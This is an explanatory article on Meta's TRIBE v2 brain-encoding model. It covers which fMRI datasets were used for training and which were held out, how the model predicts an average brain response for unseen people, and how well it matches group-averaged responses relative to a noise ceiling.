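# TRIBE v2: predicting brain activity for new people, languages and tasks

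## What is TRIBE v2, and what was kept out of its training?

TRIBE v2 is an artificial intelligence model that predicts how the human brain responds to films, sounds and speech. The technology company Meta released it on 26 March 2026. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model takes in a video, its soundtrack and a transcript of the speech, or whichever of these are available. For each second, it predicts the activity that a brain scanner would record at 20,484 points on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and at 8,802 points in deeper structures. TRIBE stands for "TRImodal Brain Encoder", after the three kinds of input.

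Brain experiments are slow and expensive because every new question needs new volunteers in a scanner. Meta hopes that researchers will try an experiment on the model before booking a scanner. That only makes sense if the predictions also hold for people and material outside the training data. So TRIBE v2 is interesting mostly for what Meta kept out of its training, and for how well the model predicts brain activity in those cases.

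### Scanning a brain and predicting the scan

The scanning method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures nerve cell activity indirectly. When a patch of brain becomes more active, the oxygen level of the blood around it changes, and the scanner detects that change, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. fMRI covers the whole brain at a resolution of millimetres but takes only one sample every second or two (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*). The signal peaks roughly five seconds after the sight or sound that caused it, so TRIBE v2 pairs each stretch of brain activity with what the person saw and heard five seconds earlier.

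An encoding model predicts this signal from the stimulus. A decoding model does the reverse, using brain activity to work out what the person saw or heard. *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for building an encoding model from spoken stories. The researchers first turn the stimulus into numbers. In one version, each word gets 985 numbers that reflect which other words it tends to occur with, so "I reached over" becomes a table of three rows and 985 columns. People speak about six words in the two seconds the scanner takes to record one image, so the researchers then reduce the numbers to one set per image and delay them to match the slow response of the blood. For each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) in each person, they fit a separate linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict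 the measured signal from these numbers. They test the model on a story they left out of the fitting.

A model built this way works for only one person and requires hours of scanning that person. TRIBE v2 follows the same general method but changes two parts. First, it takes the numbers that describe the stimulus from the inner layers of three existing AI models: Llama 3.2 for text, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 for sound and V-JEPA 2 for video. These are called frozen encoders because Meta left their weights unchanged. Second, it replaces the thousands of separate regressions with one transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which Meta trained on many people together. One of the transformer's output layers learned to predict brain activity without information about whose brain it was, and TRIBE v2 uses that layer to make predictions for people who were not in its training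 data.

To score a prediction, researchers compare two curves, the predicted and the measured signal at the same spot in the brain. The standard measure is the Pearson correlation, r. With p for the predicted values, m for the measured ones, and p̄ and m̄ for their averages over time, it is:

r = Σ(pₜ − p̄)(mₜ − m̄) / √[ Σ(pₜ − p̄)² × Σ(mₜ − m̄)² ]

r is 1 when the curves rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one is the mirror image of the other. It doesn't depend on the size of the swings, so a prediction that moves at the right moments but only half as far as the real signal still gets 1. A high r is therefore evidence that the prediction has the right timing and shape, but not that it has the right strength. d'Ascoli and colleagues calculate r for each brain region in each person and call the average over all of them the encoding score.

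These scores look low compared with correlations in other fields. Even the best models often score only 0.2 or 0.3, partly because fMRI is so noisy that the same person watching the same film twice produces different signals. Even a perfect model could not predict that noise, and the highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling. A score is hard to interpret without knowing roughly where that ceiling is.

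Meta's claims centre on "zero-shot" prediction, a term from machine learning. A prediction is zero-shot if the model makes it for a person, language or task it was not trained on, without any further training. If the model is first adjusted using some of the new person's scans, that is fine-tuning, and its predictions for that person are no longer zero-shot.

### What Meta released and what it claimed

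In *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), Meta described the model as "a digital twin of human neural activity" and promised "zero-shot predictions for new subjects, languages, and tasks". Meta released the paper, code, trained weights and an interactive demonstration with the announcement. The weights and code are licensed under CC BY-NC, which lets anyone use and adapt them for non-commercial purposes with credit.

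In the abstract of the paper's 7 May 2026 version, d'Ascoli and colleagues claim accurate predictions for "novel stimuli, tasks and subjects". That list omits new languages, one of the three claims.

Meta's advertised 70-fold gain in resolution over "similar models" is also hard to reconcile with the paper. The Decoder, in *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*, accordingly reported a jump from 1,000 voxels to 70,000. But the points on the cortex and in the deeper structures add up to 29,286, about 29 times the resolution of Meta's earlier model.

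That earlier model, TRIBE v1, had a narrower job. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, trained it on four people and had it predict the average signal in each of 1,000 brain regions, or parcels. They entered it in Algonauts 2025, a contest to predict the brain activity of those same four people during films that the models had not trained on. It came first of 263 teams with a mean score of 0.2146. The runner-up had 0.2096, and the field was even tighter than that suggests: Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, report that the second-placed team and their own, which came fourth, had versions scoring 0.2125 and 0.2117 that missed the deadline. They put Meta's win down to the way it averaged many trained copies of the model. Nobody tested v1 on a new person. (A table in the TRIBE v2 paper credits the contest result to v2, but the scores in it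 are those of v1.)

The contest also gives a first idea of how much worse v1 does on unfamiliar material. It scored 0.3195 on a new season of *Friends*, after training on six earlier ones, and 0.1686 on a silent, black-and-white Charlie Chaplin film. The v1 team estimated the noise ceiling from two films that each participant had watched twice. If a region's responses to the two viewings correlate at ρ, its ceiling is √(2 / (1 + 1/ρ)), so a region with a ρ of only 0.2 has a ceiling of about 0.58. On average v1 reached 0.54 of the ceiling. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe this as 54% of the explainable variance, but the figure should be nearer 30%, because explained variance is the square of the correlation.

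Scores for the two versions are not directly comparable. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at single points on the cortex, which is noisier than the average over a parcel. Meta also removed slow drifts from the recordings before training v2, because it found that the model could use them to raise its score in regions that are otherwise hard to predict. The contest data still contained those drifts. Removing them lowers the scores but makes them a better measure of how well the model predicts brain activity.

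### Twenty-five people in, 695 people out

All the recordings used for TRIBE v2 come from eight datasets that other research groups had already published. Meta trained the model on four of them and kept the other four out of training to test the finished model.

| Dataset | Use | What people watched or heard | People | Hours of fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | Six seasons of *Friends* and four films | 4 | 268.7 |
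| BoldMoments | Training | 1,102 three-second video clips, with sound but no speech | 10 | 61.9 |
| Lebel2023 | Training | Spoken stories in English | 8 | 85.8 |
| Wen2017 | Training | Silent video clips | 3 | 35.2 |
| Training total | | | 25 | 451.6 |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database (NNDb) | Held out | One of ten full-length films | 86 | 160.6 |
| Le Petit Prince | Held out | An audiobook of *The Little Prince* | 112 | 180.2 |
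| Narratives | Held out | Spoken stories in English | 321 | 146.6 |
| Human Connectome Project (HCP) | Held out | Short film clips | 176 | 178.7 |
| Held-out total | | | 695 | 666.1 |

The training half has few people with a lot of data each, about 18 hours on average, while the held-out half has many people with a little under an hour each. d'Ascoli and colleagues say they divided the data this way because models learn better from long recordings of a few people, and because it takes many people to get a reliable average response to test against. The four Courtois NeuroMod participants, at 67 hours each, supply about 60% of the training half. Not all of its 451.6 hours went into fitting the model, since Meta set aside roughly a tenth of the films and stories in the training datasets to check progress and decide when to stop training.

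Many accounts of TRIBE v2 get this division wrong and say the model was trained on more than 700 people. Meta's announcement makes this mistake easy. It says that v1 was trained on four individuals and that for v2 "we leverage a massive dataset of more than 700 healthy volunteers", which most readers will take as the size of the new training set. The Decoder reported training on 720 subjects and more than 1,000 hours of fMRI, and heise online, in *Meta FAIR*, reported more than 700 individuals and over 1,115 hours. Research papers have repeated the error too. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, a July 2026 paper that uses the model to study video engagement, says it was trained on "700+ individuals". Even *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues, 2026), whose authors work at Meta and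 include two of the lead researchers on TRIBE v2, describes training on "over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 subjects".

The figure of 720 is the sum of both halves of the table. The settings of the publicly downloadable model confirm that its training data were Courtois NeuroMod, BoldMoments, Lebel2023 and Wen2017. They include a numbered slot for each of 25 people and none for anyone from the held-out datasets. Brain Encoding Response Generator, an outside software toolkit, lists the same four datasets in its entry for the model, *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*.

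Counting the 695 people as training data makes TRIBE v2 sound less impressive than it is, because good predictions for people it was trained on wouldn't show that it works for new people. The first version was trained on four people and v2 on 25, and whatever v2 gets right about the other 695, it learned from those 25. The exception is a separate experiment whose results are not zero-shot, because d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned the model on half of each held-out person's recordings to see whether it could pick up individual traits.

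The paper makes a few errors in describing the held-out data, but they don't affect how the data was divided. Its text says 167 people in the HCP dataset watched "a full movie", while its table lists 176 people. The table is correct. *A conserved node degree-based backbone and flexible hub organization of brain connectome*, a study of the same recordings, also reports that 176 people finished all four film sessions. They watched short clips, not a full movie. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* describes 14 main clips from independent and Hollywood films, ranging from about one minute to a little over four minutes.

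### What counts as new

"Unseen" covers several different things in the claims about TRIBE v2, and a model could manage some of them while failing at others.

The easiest test is predicting a person's brain responses to a new film or story after the model has trained on hours of recordings from that same person. The Algonauts contest tested v1 this way, and Meta tests v2 this way on the tenth of the material it set aside from the training datasets.

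Predicting responses for a new person is harder, because brains differ in shape and in where exactly each function sits. TRIBE v2 was tested on 695 held-out people. In zero-shot tests, it tries to predict the average response of a group of them, which is easier than predicting any one member's response. Each person also watched or heard something the model had not trained on, in a study it had not trained on. A good score is therefore stronger evidence that the model generalizes than success with new people alone would be. A poor score would be hard to interpret, because the design can't show whether the unfamiliar brains or the unfamiliar material caused it.

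A change of study can also bring a different scanner and a different way of cleaning up the recordings. Because d'Ascoli and colleagues could not process all eight datasets in the same way, they used the signals in most of them as the original teams had prepared them. All four training datasets were recorded on scanners with a magnet strength of 3 tesla. The held-out HCP data were recorded at 7 tesla, which gives a cleaner signal. For NNDb, the paper lists 3 tesla, but *When abstract becomes concrete, naturalistic encoding of concepts in the brain*, a study that analysed the same recordings, describes a 1.5 tesla scanner. If that is correct, the held-out data include both a stronger and a weaker scanner than any in training, and Meta's test was somewhat harder than it appears from the paper.

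There is much less evidence for new languages. The spoken stories in training are in English, as are those in Narratives, whose listeners all reported being fluent in English. The only held-out dataset designed around more than one language is Le Petit Prince, a set of audiobook fMRI recordings that Li, Bhattasali and colleagues (2022) published in *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus*.

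"Tasks" is the least clear of the three terms in Meta's announcement. d'Ascoli and colleagues write at one point that their 25 training participants performed "four different tasks": silent video, video with sound, speech, and films with dialogue. In that sense, the four held-out datasets contain no new task, because people in them listened to stories or watched films, and the model had trained on both. Yet the caption of the figure showing these results refers to generalizing "zero-shot to new tasks and subjects".

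In a stronger sense, a new "task" is a new kind of experiment, such as the classic laboratory design in which participants see a photograph of a face for one second, wait, and then see a house. None of the eight datasets uses that design, though the three-second clips of BoldMoments come closest. Meta tested TRIBE v2 on such designs with a ninth collection, Individual Brain Charting, whose participants are not among the 720. Any claim that the model can predict new tasks in this sense has to rest on that test and on tests by others. Benchetrit and colleagues, who gave the model still pictures as three-second videos in which nothing moves, call this use "significantly out-of-distribution", meaning far from anything in the training data.

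Even in the stronger sense, a task for TRIBE v2 is always something to watch, hear or read. The model cannot represent a person making a choice, pressing a button or trying to remember a list. D'Ascoli and colleagues name this treatment of the brain as a passive observer among the model's more basic limits.

### Did any film or story end up on both sides?

If a held-out group had watched one of the training films, the model could score well on those people by repeating what it had learned about the film from others. This does not seem to be a problem here. The training set has *Friends*, *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the nature documentary *Life*. None of these is among the ten films in the NNDb dataset, described in *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli* (Aliko, Huang and colleagues, 2020). One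 of the ten, *Pulp Fiction*, was not in the training data of either version, but it was a test film in the Algonauts contest, so Meta's team had already seen how v1 did on it with other viewers. The HCP clips are so short that any film shared with the training set would affect a few minutes of material at most.

It is a little less certain that no story appears in both the training data and Narratives. The 27 stories that all eight Lebel2023 participants heard come from The Moth, a podcast on which people tell true stories from their own lives, and none of their titles appears in Narratives. Three of the eight heard 57 more stories, from The Moth and from the *New York Times* series Modern Love. Meta evidently trained on these as well, because its table gives 16.1 hours of audio for the dataset and the 27 core stories last only about six. Narratives also draws on The Moth. *Shared functional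 specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* notes that *I Knew You Were Black*, which 40 people heard, was performed for the Moth Radio Hour. Any duplicate would be among the 57 extra stories, but it is more likely that the two datasets share only a genre. The model trained on people telling autobiographical stories alone on a stage, and part of Narratives is the same kind of material, although the collection also has fiction and people recalling events in the scanner.

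The frozen encoders may already have been trained on some of the material used in the brain recordings. Meta trained Llama 3.2 on an enormous amount of text before connecting it to brain data. *The Little Prince* is among the most translated books in the world, and scripts, subtitles and plot summaries of well-known films are all over the internet, so Llama's training text very likely included at least some of these. The training data for the video and sound encoders may also have included some of the clips. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

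This would not be a leak in the usual sense, because none of the three encoders learned from brain recordings. They could not have learned how the auditory cortex responds to a story just from its text. But familiarity could still help, because a language model that knows the story can better predict where each sentence is heading. Its internal activity may then track a listener's brain more closely than it would for an unfamiliar text. The held-out material is therefore new to the part of TRIBE v2 that learned from brain recordings, but perhaps not to the encoders. Testing on stories written after the encoders were trained would show how much this matters.

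## How can a model predict a brain it has never measured?

TRIBE v2 makes its zero-shot predictions without any information about the person, such as a scan, an age or a first language. It therefore gives everyone the same prediction for a given clip, which is an estimate of how people respond on average. To make this estimate, the model has to separate what its 25 training participants had in common from what was particular to each of them. It does this in its last layer, after several steps that turn the clip into numbers.

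### From a film clip to a table of numbers

Suppose a researcher gives the model a 100-second clip of two people arguing. According to the model's entry in Brain Encoding Response Generator, the software first extracts the soundtrack, then a speech recognition program called WhisperX lists each word with the time at which it occurs. The model needs these times to line the words up with the picture and the sound. It also needs them for written text, which has no recording, so the software converts the text to speech and then transcribes it, according to the README of Meta's *TRIBE v2*. As a result, the model gets the same kind of input for silent reading as for listening.

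d'Ascoli and colleagues feed the picture, the sound and the words to separate frozen encoders. For every half-second, the video encoder, V-JEPA 2 Giant, takes in 64 frames from the preceding four seconds. The sound encoder, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, processes stretches of up to a minute and produces 50 sets of numbers per second, which the software reduces to two per second. The text encoder, Llama-3.2-3B, processes each word together with up to 1,024 preceding words, so "key" gets different numbers in a quarrel about a lost key than in a piano lesson. If several words fall in the same half-second, the software adds up their numbers.

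An encoder's early layers tend to reflect simple properties of the input, and its later layers more abstract ones. The released model uses only the layers from the middle of each encoder upwards, according to its settings on Hugging Face, the site where Meta published it. A small trainable layer compresses each of the three streams to 384 numbers per half-second, and the software joins them into one row of 1,152. The kitchen clip is now a table with 200 rows and 1,152 columns.

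Because the encoders never change, Meta could run every film and story through them once and store the results. That took 24 hours on 128 graphics processors. Training the rest of the model took less than a day on one processor.

The table then goes to a transformer with eight layers. Each layer rewrites every row as a weighted mixture of the rows in the 100-second window, calculating the weights from the rows' contents. Eight attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The row for one moment can then include information about earlier moments, which helps because the blood signal is spread over several seconds and the response to a line of dialogue depends on what came before. When d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the transformer from the first version of the model, its encoding score fell from 0.31 to 0.23.

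The transformer mixes information both forward and backward in time, so its prediction for second 40 can use what happens at second 60. The sound encoder uses later sound in the same way. This is legitimate because the model's only input is still the stimulus. But viewers haven't seen the next 20 seconds of a film, so the transformer is a poor guide to how a brain processes a film as it unfolds.

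Finally, the software averages the rows in pairs, which leaves one row per second. The output layer then turns each row into 20,484 values, one for each vertex. With the five-second shift, second 20 of the clip lines up with second 25 in the scanner. Meta's code trains a separate model for the 8,802 voxels in deeper brain structures.

### One shared model and 25 personal maps

Up to the output layer, everything in the model is the same for all participants. The output layer is different for each of them. d'Ascoli and colleagues call it the subject block and describe it as a three-dimensional array of weights, or tensor, with the shape people × model dimension × targets. For the cortex that is 25 × 1,152 × 20,484. Each person has one slice, and the slice is an ordinary linear map from the shared features to that person's cortex. If h₁ to h₁₁₅₂ are the features for one second, the prediction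 for person s at vertex v is:

prediction(s, v) = Σ_d W(s, d, v) × h_d + b(s, v)

W holds the weights and b is a constant for each person and vertex. One slice has about 23.6 million weights, and all 25 have 590 million. (The released model has an extra layer that first widens the features from 1,152 to 2,048, so its slices are nearly twice as large.)

This arrangement lets the model learn from many people without assuming that their brains are identical. Two viewers' brains may both respond when a face appears on screen, but most strongly at points a centimetre apart. The transformer can learn from both viewers that faces trigger a response, and each person's map places that response where it occurs in that person's brain.

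Meta's researchers took the idea from earlier work on decoding. In *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings*, Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) built a model that uses electrical or magnetic recordings of the brain to identify which three seconds of speech a person heard. When they removed the layer specific to each person, the model's top ten guesses included the right segment in 30.2% of cases, a drop of 17.3 percentage points. The benefit of pooling people's data looks smaller for predicting fMRI. The first version of TRIBE scored 0.31 when d'Ascoli and colleagues trained it on its four participants together, and 0.29 when they trained it on each separately.

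A new person has no slice in the tensor, and without scans of that person there is nothing to fit one to.

### A 26th map for nobody in particular

Meta's solution is to train an extra map that isn't tied to any one person. Each training example pairs 100 seconds of one person's scan with whatever that person was watching or hearing. The features normally go through that person's own map, but with a probability of 0.1 they go through the extra map instead, regardless of who was scanned. D'Ascoli and colleagues call the extra map the "unseen subject" layer and the procedure subject dropout.

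Meta's *Source code for neuraltrain.models.common* adds one slot to the 25 in the tensor. For each training example, the code has a 10% chance of replacing the participant's number with that of the extra slot, but the model still has to predict that participant's scan. Over training, the 26th map therefore gets about a tenth of every participant's examples, with no indication of whose they are.

For this to work, the features must not reveal the person's identity either. According to the paper, the model adds a "subject embedding", a set of numbers specific to each participant, to the features before they enter the transformer. That would give the 26th map information about whose scan it had to predict. However, the released model's settings turn the subject embedding off.

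The code uses the 26th map alone, although the documentation describes the relevant option as "average_subjects", which suggests averaging the 25 personal maps. Training only those 25 and averaging them afterwards would have been simpler, but some of them could not be trained on speech. The three people in Wen2017, for example, only watched silent clips. In their maps, the weights that matter only for speech would stay close to their random starting values, and averaging would mix this noise into every prediction for a podcast. The 26th map avoids this because its training on speech uses only data from people who heard some.

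The file that Meta first published probably contains only the map for the average brain, not the personal maps. It is 709 megabytes, while 26 maps at the size given in the settings would need more than 4 gigabytes at standard precision.

### Why the result is an average

Meta trained the transformer and the maps together to minimise the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured values. Training ran for up to 15 passes through the data in batches of 16 windows, and stopped early if the correlation on the held-back films and stories had not improved for three passes. (The released model's settings differ slightly, with batches of eight and no early stopping.)

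It is the squared error that turns the 26th map into an average. Suppose that n people watch the same second of film, and that the signals at one vertex are y₁ to yₙ. The features are the same for all of them because the film is the same. Without knowing whose scan it is, the map can only give a single value, c, for everyone. Its mean squared error is:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)² = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² + (c − ȳ)²

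Here ȳ is the mean of the n signals. The first term on the right is the variance, which measures how much the people differ from one another and does not depend on c. The second term is zero only when c equals ȳ. Training therefore pushes the output towards the mean.

Take three invented people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and their signals at one vertex at four moments in the kitchen clip:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
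|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Chloe | −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

At moment 1, predicting the mean of 0.5 misses Ana by 0.7, Ben by 0.1 and Chloe by 0.8, for a mean squared error of 0.38. Predicting Ana's value of 1.2 for everyone would be perfect for Ana, but the mean squared error would rise to 0.87. Even predicting Ben's value of 0.6, which is close to the mean, would give a slightly higher error of 0.39.

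Now suppose a fourth person, Dan, watches the clip. If nobody has scanned him and he is the same sort of person as the other three, 0.5 is also the best available guess for him. In this sense, TRIBE v2 can predict a brain it has never measured. The guess may still be bad, because Dan could respond as Chloe did, and then the prediction for moment 1 would have the wrong sign. A closer prediction would require scanning Dan and fine-tuning the model on his scans.

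The mean in the table is also flatter than each person's response. Each person's signal covers a range of 2.1, but the mean covers only 1.7, because Ana's highest and lowest points come at different moments from those of the other two. The flattening is much stronger in real data. Scanner noise differs from one recording to the next, and no model can predict it from the film, so the best guess is even closer to zero. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) reports that, for a 52-second colour video with sound, the middle 95% of the model's predicted values lay between about −0.35 and 0.54. Meta had rescaled the recordings to a standard deviation of 1, so 95% of measured values would typically lie between about −2 and 2.

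TRIBE v2 predicts an average response, so running it 20 times gives the same prediction 20 times, not 20 somewhat different virtual volunteers. Researchers planning an experiment usually want to know how many people they must scan. That depends on how much people differ, which is the variance term in the formula above, and TRIBE v2 doesn't predict it. Researchers can use the model to suggest where to expect an effect in the average brain, but not to work out how many volunteers they need to detect it.

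The real training data are also messier than the example, because the 25 participants did not all watch or hear the same things. For *Friends*, the average is over four people. For the spoken stories, it is over eight people for 27 stories and only three for the other 57. If every recording counts equally, people with more hours in the scanner also influence the average more. The four Courtois NeuroMod participants would then dominate whatever the model learned about films with dialogue. Meta's code includes a tool for weighting participants, but d'Ascoli and colleagues don't describe any weighting. TRIBE v2's "average" is that of a few heavily scanned volunteers, and only testing can show how well it matches the average of hundreds of other people.

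### Podcasts and silent films

The kitchen clip has a picture, sound and speech, but a podcast has no picture and a silent film has no sound or speech. A model that had always received all three inputs could produce nonsense when one was missing. To prevent this, Meta used a second kind of dropout during training, called modality dropout. Each input has a 0.3 probability of being replaced with zeros, and the software draws again if all three would be zeroed. A window from a film therefore keeps all three inputs about 35% of the time, loses one about 45% of the time and loses two about 19% of the time.

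The training data also have gaps, since the Lebel2023 participants only listened and the Wen2017 clips have no sound. Missing inputs are therefore common in training, but they may still put the model at a disadvantage. *RABBiT* (2026), which introduces a rival model for brain responses to speech, compares the two models on spoken stories with TRIBE v2's video input set to zero. It notes that modality dropout exposed TRIBE v2 to missing inputs during training, but that Meta still optimised the model for the case where all inputs are present.

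Dropout also helps with films. In most scenes the three inputs overlap a good deal. A slammed door, for example, can be both seen and heard. A model could therefore rely on the most useful input and neglect the others. Removing inputs at random forces it to learn something from each one.

### A common map of the cortex

Averaging Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's signals at one vertex only makes sense if the vertex is the same place in all three brains. Brains differ in size and folding, so researchers first fit each one to a common template. The original teams had already done this for most of the recordings Meta used, but with three different templates. Meta then transferred all the recordings to fsaverage5, a standard model of the cortical surface with 10,242 vertices in each hemisphere. For each vertex, the software takes the signal from within 3 millimetres of the point halfway between the inner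 and outer boundaries of the cortex.

The 26th map needs a shared surface, because otherwise vertex 5,000 would be a different piece of tissue in every participant. But the surface only matches anatomy. If Ana's face-selective area lies slightly further forward than Ben's, the surface doesn't correct for the difference. Their personal maps can, but the 26th map can only spread a weaker response over both places. The average brain is therefore blurred in space as well as flattened over time, and the blurring is worse in regions where the position of functional areas varies more between people.

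Some methods match brains by function. Hyperalignment, for example, matches points in two brains that respond alike to the same film. As d'Ascoli and colleagues note, it requires people to have watched or heard the same material. TRIBE v2 doesn't, so Meta could combine four datasets that had almost nothing in common.

### Lost positions and removed drifts

Two decisions about the data limit what the model can predict. One was Meta's decision to average the video encoder's output over the whole picture. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and produces a set of numbers for each, and keeping all of them would have made the data too large to handle. The averaged numbers still reflect that the scene contains a face or that something is moving, but they hold little or no information about where. The early visual areas of the brain are organised by position, so what appears to the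 left of the point a person is looking at activates the right hemisphere, and vice versa. d'Ascoli and colleagues expected the averaging to hurt predictions in these areas, and Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, found that the model predicts no such difference between left and right.

The other decision was to remove slow drifts from the recordings. During a long scan, the signal at a vertex can slowly rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the film, such as the scanner warming up or the head shifting. If the drift is similar from one session to the next, a model can predict it by estimating from the stimulus how much of the session has passed. For instance, Llama has only a few preceding words at the start of a story, but 1,024 later on. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's long window, and saw it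 most clearly in Wen2017 and Lebel2023.

Detrending can also remove real changes in brain activity, because it can't distinguish them from scanner drift. If attention fades steadily over a 15-minute story, that trend disappears from the data. Meta also rescaled the signal at each vertex to a mean of zero in every session, which removes any difference in overall level between sessions. As a result, TRIBE v2 can predict which moments of a film will raise or lower activity in a region, but it couldn't learn from this data whether one film activates the region more than another watched in a different session.

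## How well does it predict the average response of new people?

Because TRIBE v2 gives everyone the same prediction, d'Ascoli and colleagues tested it mainly against the average response of each held-out group. Its predictions came closer to that average than most members' own scans did. This is a real success, but easier than it sounds because a single fMRI scan is mostly noise. On its best-scoring dataset, the model probably captures a little under a fifth of what the group's responses have in common.

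### The test on 695 people

The 176 people in the Human Connectome Project (HCP) dataset all watched the same film clips. Averaging their signals second by second, at each place in the cortex, gives the group-averaged response. R_group is the correlation between this average and the model's prediction. For comparison, d'Ascoli and colleagues calculate each person's "group-predictivity", the correlation between that person's signal and the group's. It measures how well one person's scan could stand in for the average.

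On all four held-out datasets, R_group was higher than the group-predictivity of most people. The lead was largest on HCP, where R_group was near 0.4, about twice the figure for the median person. The paper shows results for the other three datasets, Narratives, Le Petit Prince and NNDb, only as bars in a chart, next to bars for the linear baseline, a simpler model that Meta trained on the same inputs.

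*RABBiT*, a paper from outside Meta on a rival model for speech, tested the public version of TRIBE v2 on several of the Narratives stories. The whole-brain values of R_group fell within the range Meta had reported.

Some individuals matched their group's average better than TRIBE v2 did. The Decoder therefore went further than the paper when it said in its introduction that the model often did better than "any single person's scan".

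The best score also comes from the dataset with the least material, HCP, which has one hour of film clips, compared with four to five hours of audio in each of the two speech datasets and more than 19 hours of film in NNDb. Averaging over 176 viewers makes the response less noisy, but the score could still change noticeably with a different hour of film.

### Why a prediction can beat a scan

A person's scan contains their response to the film, mixed with the effects of things such as heartbeat, head movement, stray thoughts and the scanner's electronics. Most of these effects differ from person to person, so they largely cancel out in an average over many people. The model's output contains errors but no measurement noise, so it can resemble the average more closely than one person's scan does, even if it misses much of the response.

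A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that person i's signal at some place in the cortex is

xᵢ = s + eᵢ

where s is the response that everyone shares and eᵢ is everything else in that person's scan. Let s have a variance of 1 and eᵢ a variance of v, and let the noise be independent from person to person. The average of the other N − 1 people then contains the same s, but its noise variance is only v/(N − 1). The correlation between one person and the average of the others is

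1 / √[ (1 + v) × (1 + v/(N − 1)) ]

The first bracket reflects the noise in the person's own scan. The second reflects the noise left in the average, and it is close to 1 when the group is large. If the model's prediction correlates with the shared response s at ρ, then

R_group = ρ / √(1 + v/N)

The noise left in the average lowers both scores by almost the same factor, so the model scores higher than a typical person whenever ρ is greater than about 1/√(1 + v). This threshold falls as individual scans get noisier.

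d'Ascoli and colleagues link the model's large lead on HCP to data quality, since HCP has the strongest scanner and the most repetitions of each clip. In a group this large, though, cleaner individual scans should shrink the lead, because they raise people's scores more than the model's. More viewers per clip would raise both scores and widen the gap between them, but would leave their ratio almost unchanged. A two-fold ratio must come from noisy individual scans, a good prediction or both.

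### How much of the shared response does 0.4 capture?

Answering this question requires a noise ceiling. d'Ascoli and colleagues estimated one for the first version of TRIBE, but the paper on the second version does not report one for any of the eight datasets. The two published HCP figures are still enough for a rough estimate. The estimate below is an illustration based on the simple model above, not a result from the paper.

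The median person's correlation is about 0.2, an inference from the phrase "two-fold improvement". With N = 176, the formula gives

(1 + v) × (1 + v/175) = 1/0.2² = 25

so v is about 21. In the median scan, everything else has about 21 times the variance of the shared response.

Averaging over 176 people reduces the noise variance to about 0.12, so the ceiling for predicting the group average is 1/√1.12, or about 0.94. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examines this standard formula for averaged responses along with several other ways of estimating a ceiling. Dividing 0.4 by 0.94 gives a ρ of about 0.42. TRIBE v2 therefore captures 0.42², or 18%, of the variance in the common response.

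The same calculation shows what it would take to do as well by scanning new volunteers and averaging their responses:

| Predictor | Correlation with the group average | Share of the common response captured |
|---|---|---|
| One median person | 0.20 | 4% |
| Average of 4 people | 0.38 | 16% |
| TRIBE v2 | 0.40 | 18% |
| Average of 5 people | 0.41 | 19% |
| Average of 20 people | 0.66 | 48% |
| Perfect model of the common response | 0.94 | 100% |

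So TRIBE v2 predicts the average response about as well as four to five scanned people do. The first row also shows that the bar in Meta's comparison is low, since a model that captured only 5% of the common response would beat the median person.

The score also depends on what the prediction is compared with. The same prediction could have a correlation of 0.4 with the group average but an expected correlation of only about 0.09 with one median person's scan. Even a perfect model of the common response would get only 0.21 against that person's scan.

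### How far to trust the estimate

Rounding in the published figures makes little difference to the estimated share, which would be 16% if R_group were 0.38 and 20% if it were 0.42.

The assumption that noise is independent between recordings is more important. Maier and colleagues point out that noise shared by several recordings inflates estimates of the ceiling, because the formulas treat it as signal. If the recordings share such noise, the model captures more than 18% of the real response. The most obvious source is slow drift, which Meta removed. But if a dramatic moment changes heart rate or gaze in most viewers, that change is a reproducible effect of the film, and Maier and colleagues count it as signal. The "common response" may therefore include some changes in the blood signal that don't come from nerve cells.

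People's true responses also differ, and the simple model includes these differences in eᵢ, along with the noise. The average response of 176 people still contains the average of these differences, which a perfect model could in principle predict, so the real ceiling is between 0.94 and 1. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend giving a range, from the raw score to the score divided by that bound. Here the range is 0.40 to 0.42, or 16% to 18% of the variance, so the uncertainty about the ceiling hardly matters for a group of 176.

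### Is each person part of the average?

The paper describes the comparison with individuals in two ways. According to the text, it correlates each person's response with "the group response", which may include that person, but the chart's caption describes the comparison as being with "the average brain response of the rest of the cohort", which leaves that person out.

Including a person's own scan in the group average inflates their correlation with it, because the average then contains a little of their own noise. If all N scans were pure noise of equal strength, each would still correlate at 1/√N with their average. That is about 0.08 for the 176 people in HCP. In NNDb, 86 people watched ten different films, so each average covers only about nine people and the correlation would be about 0.33.

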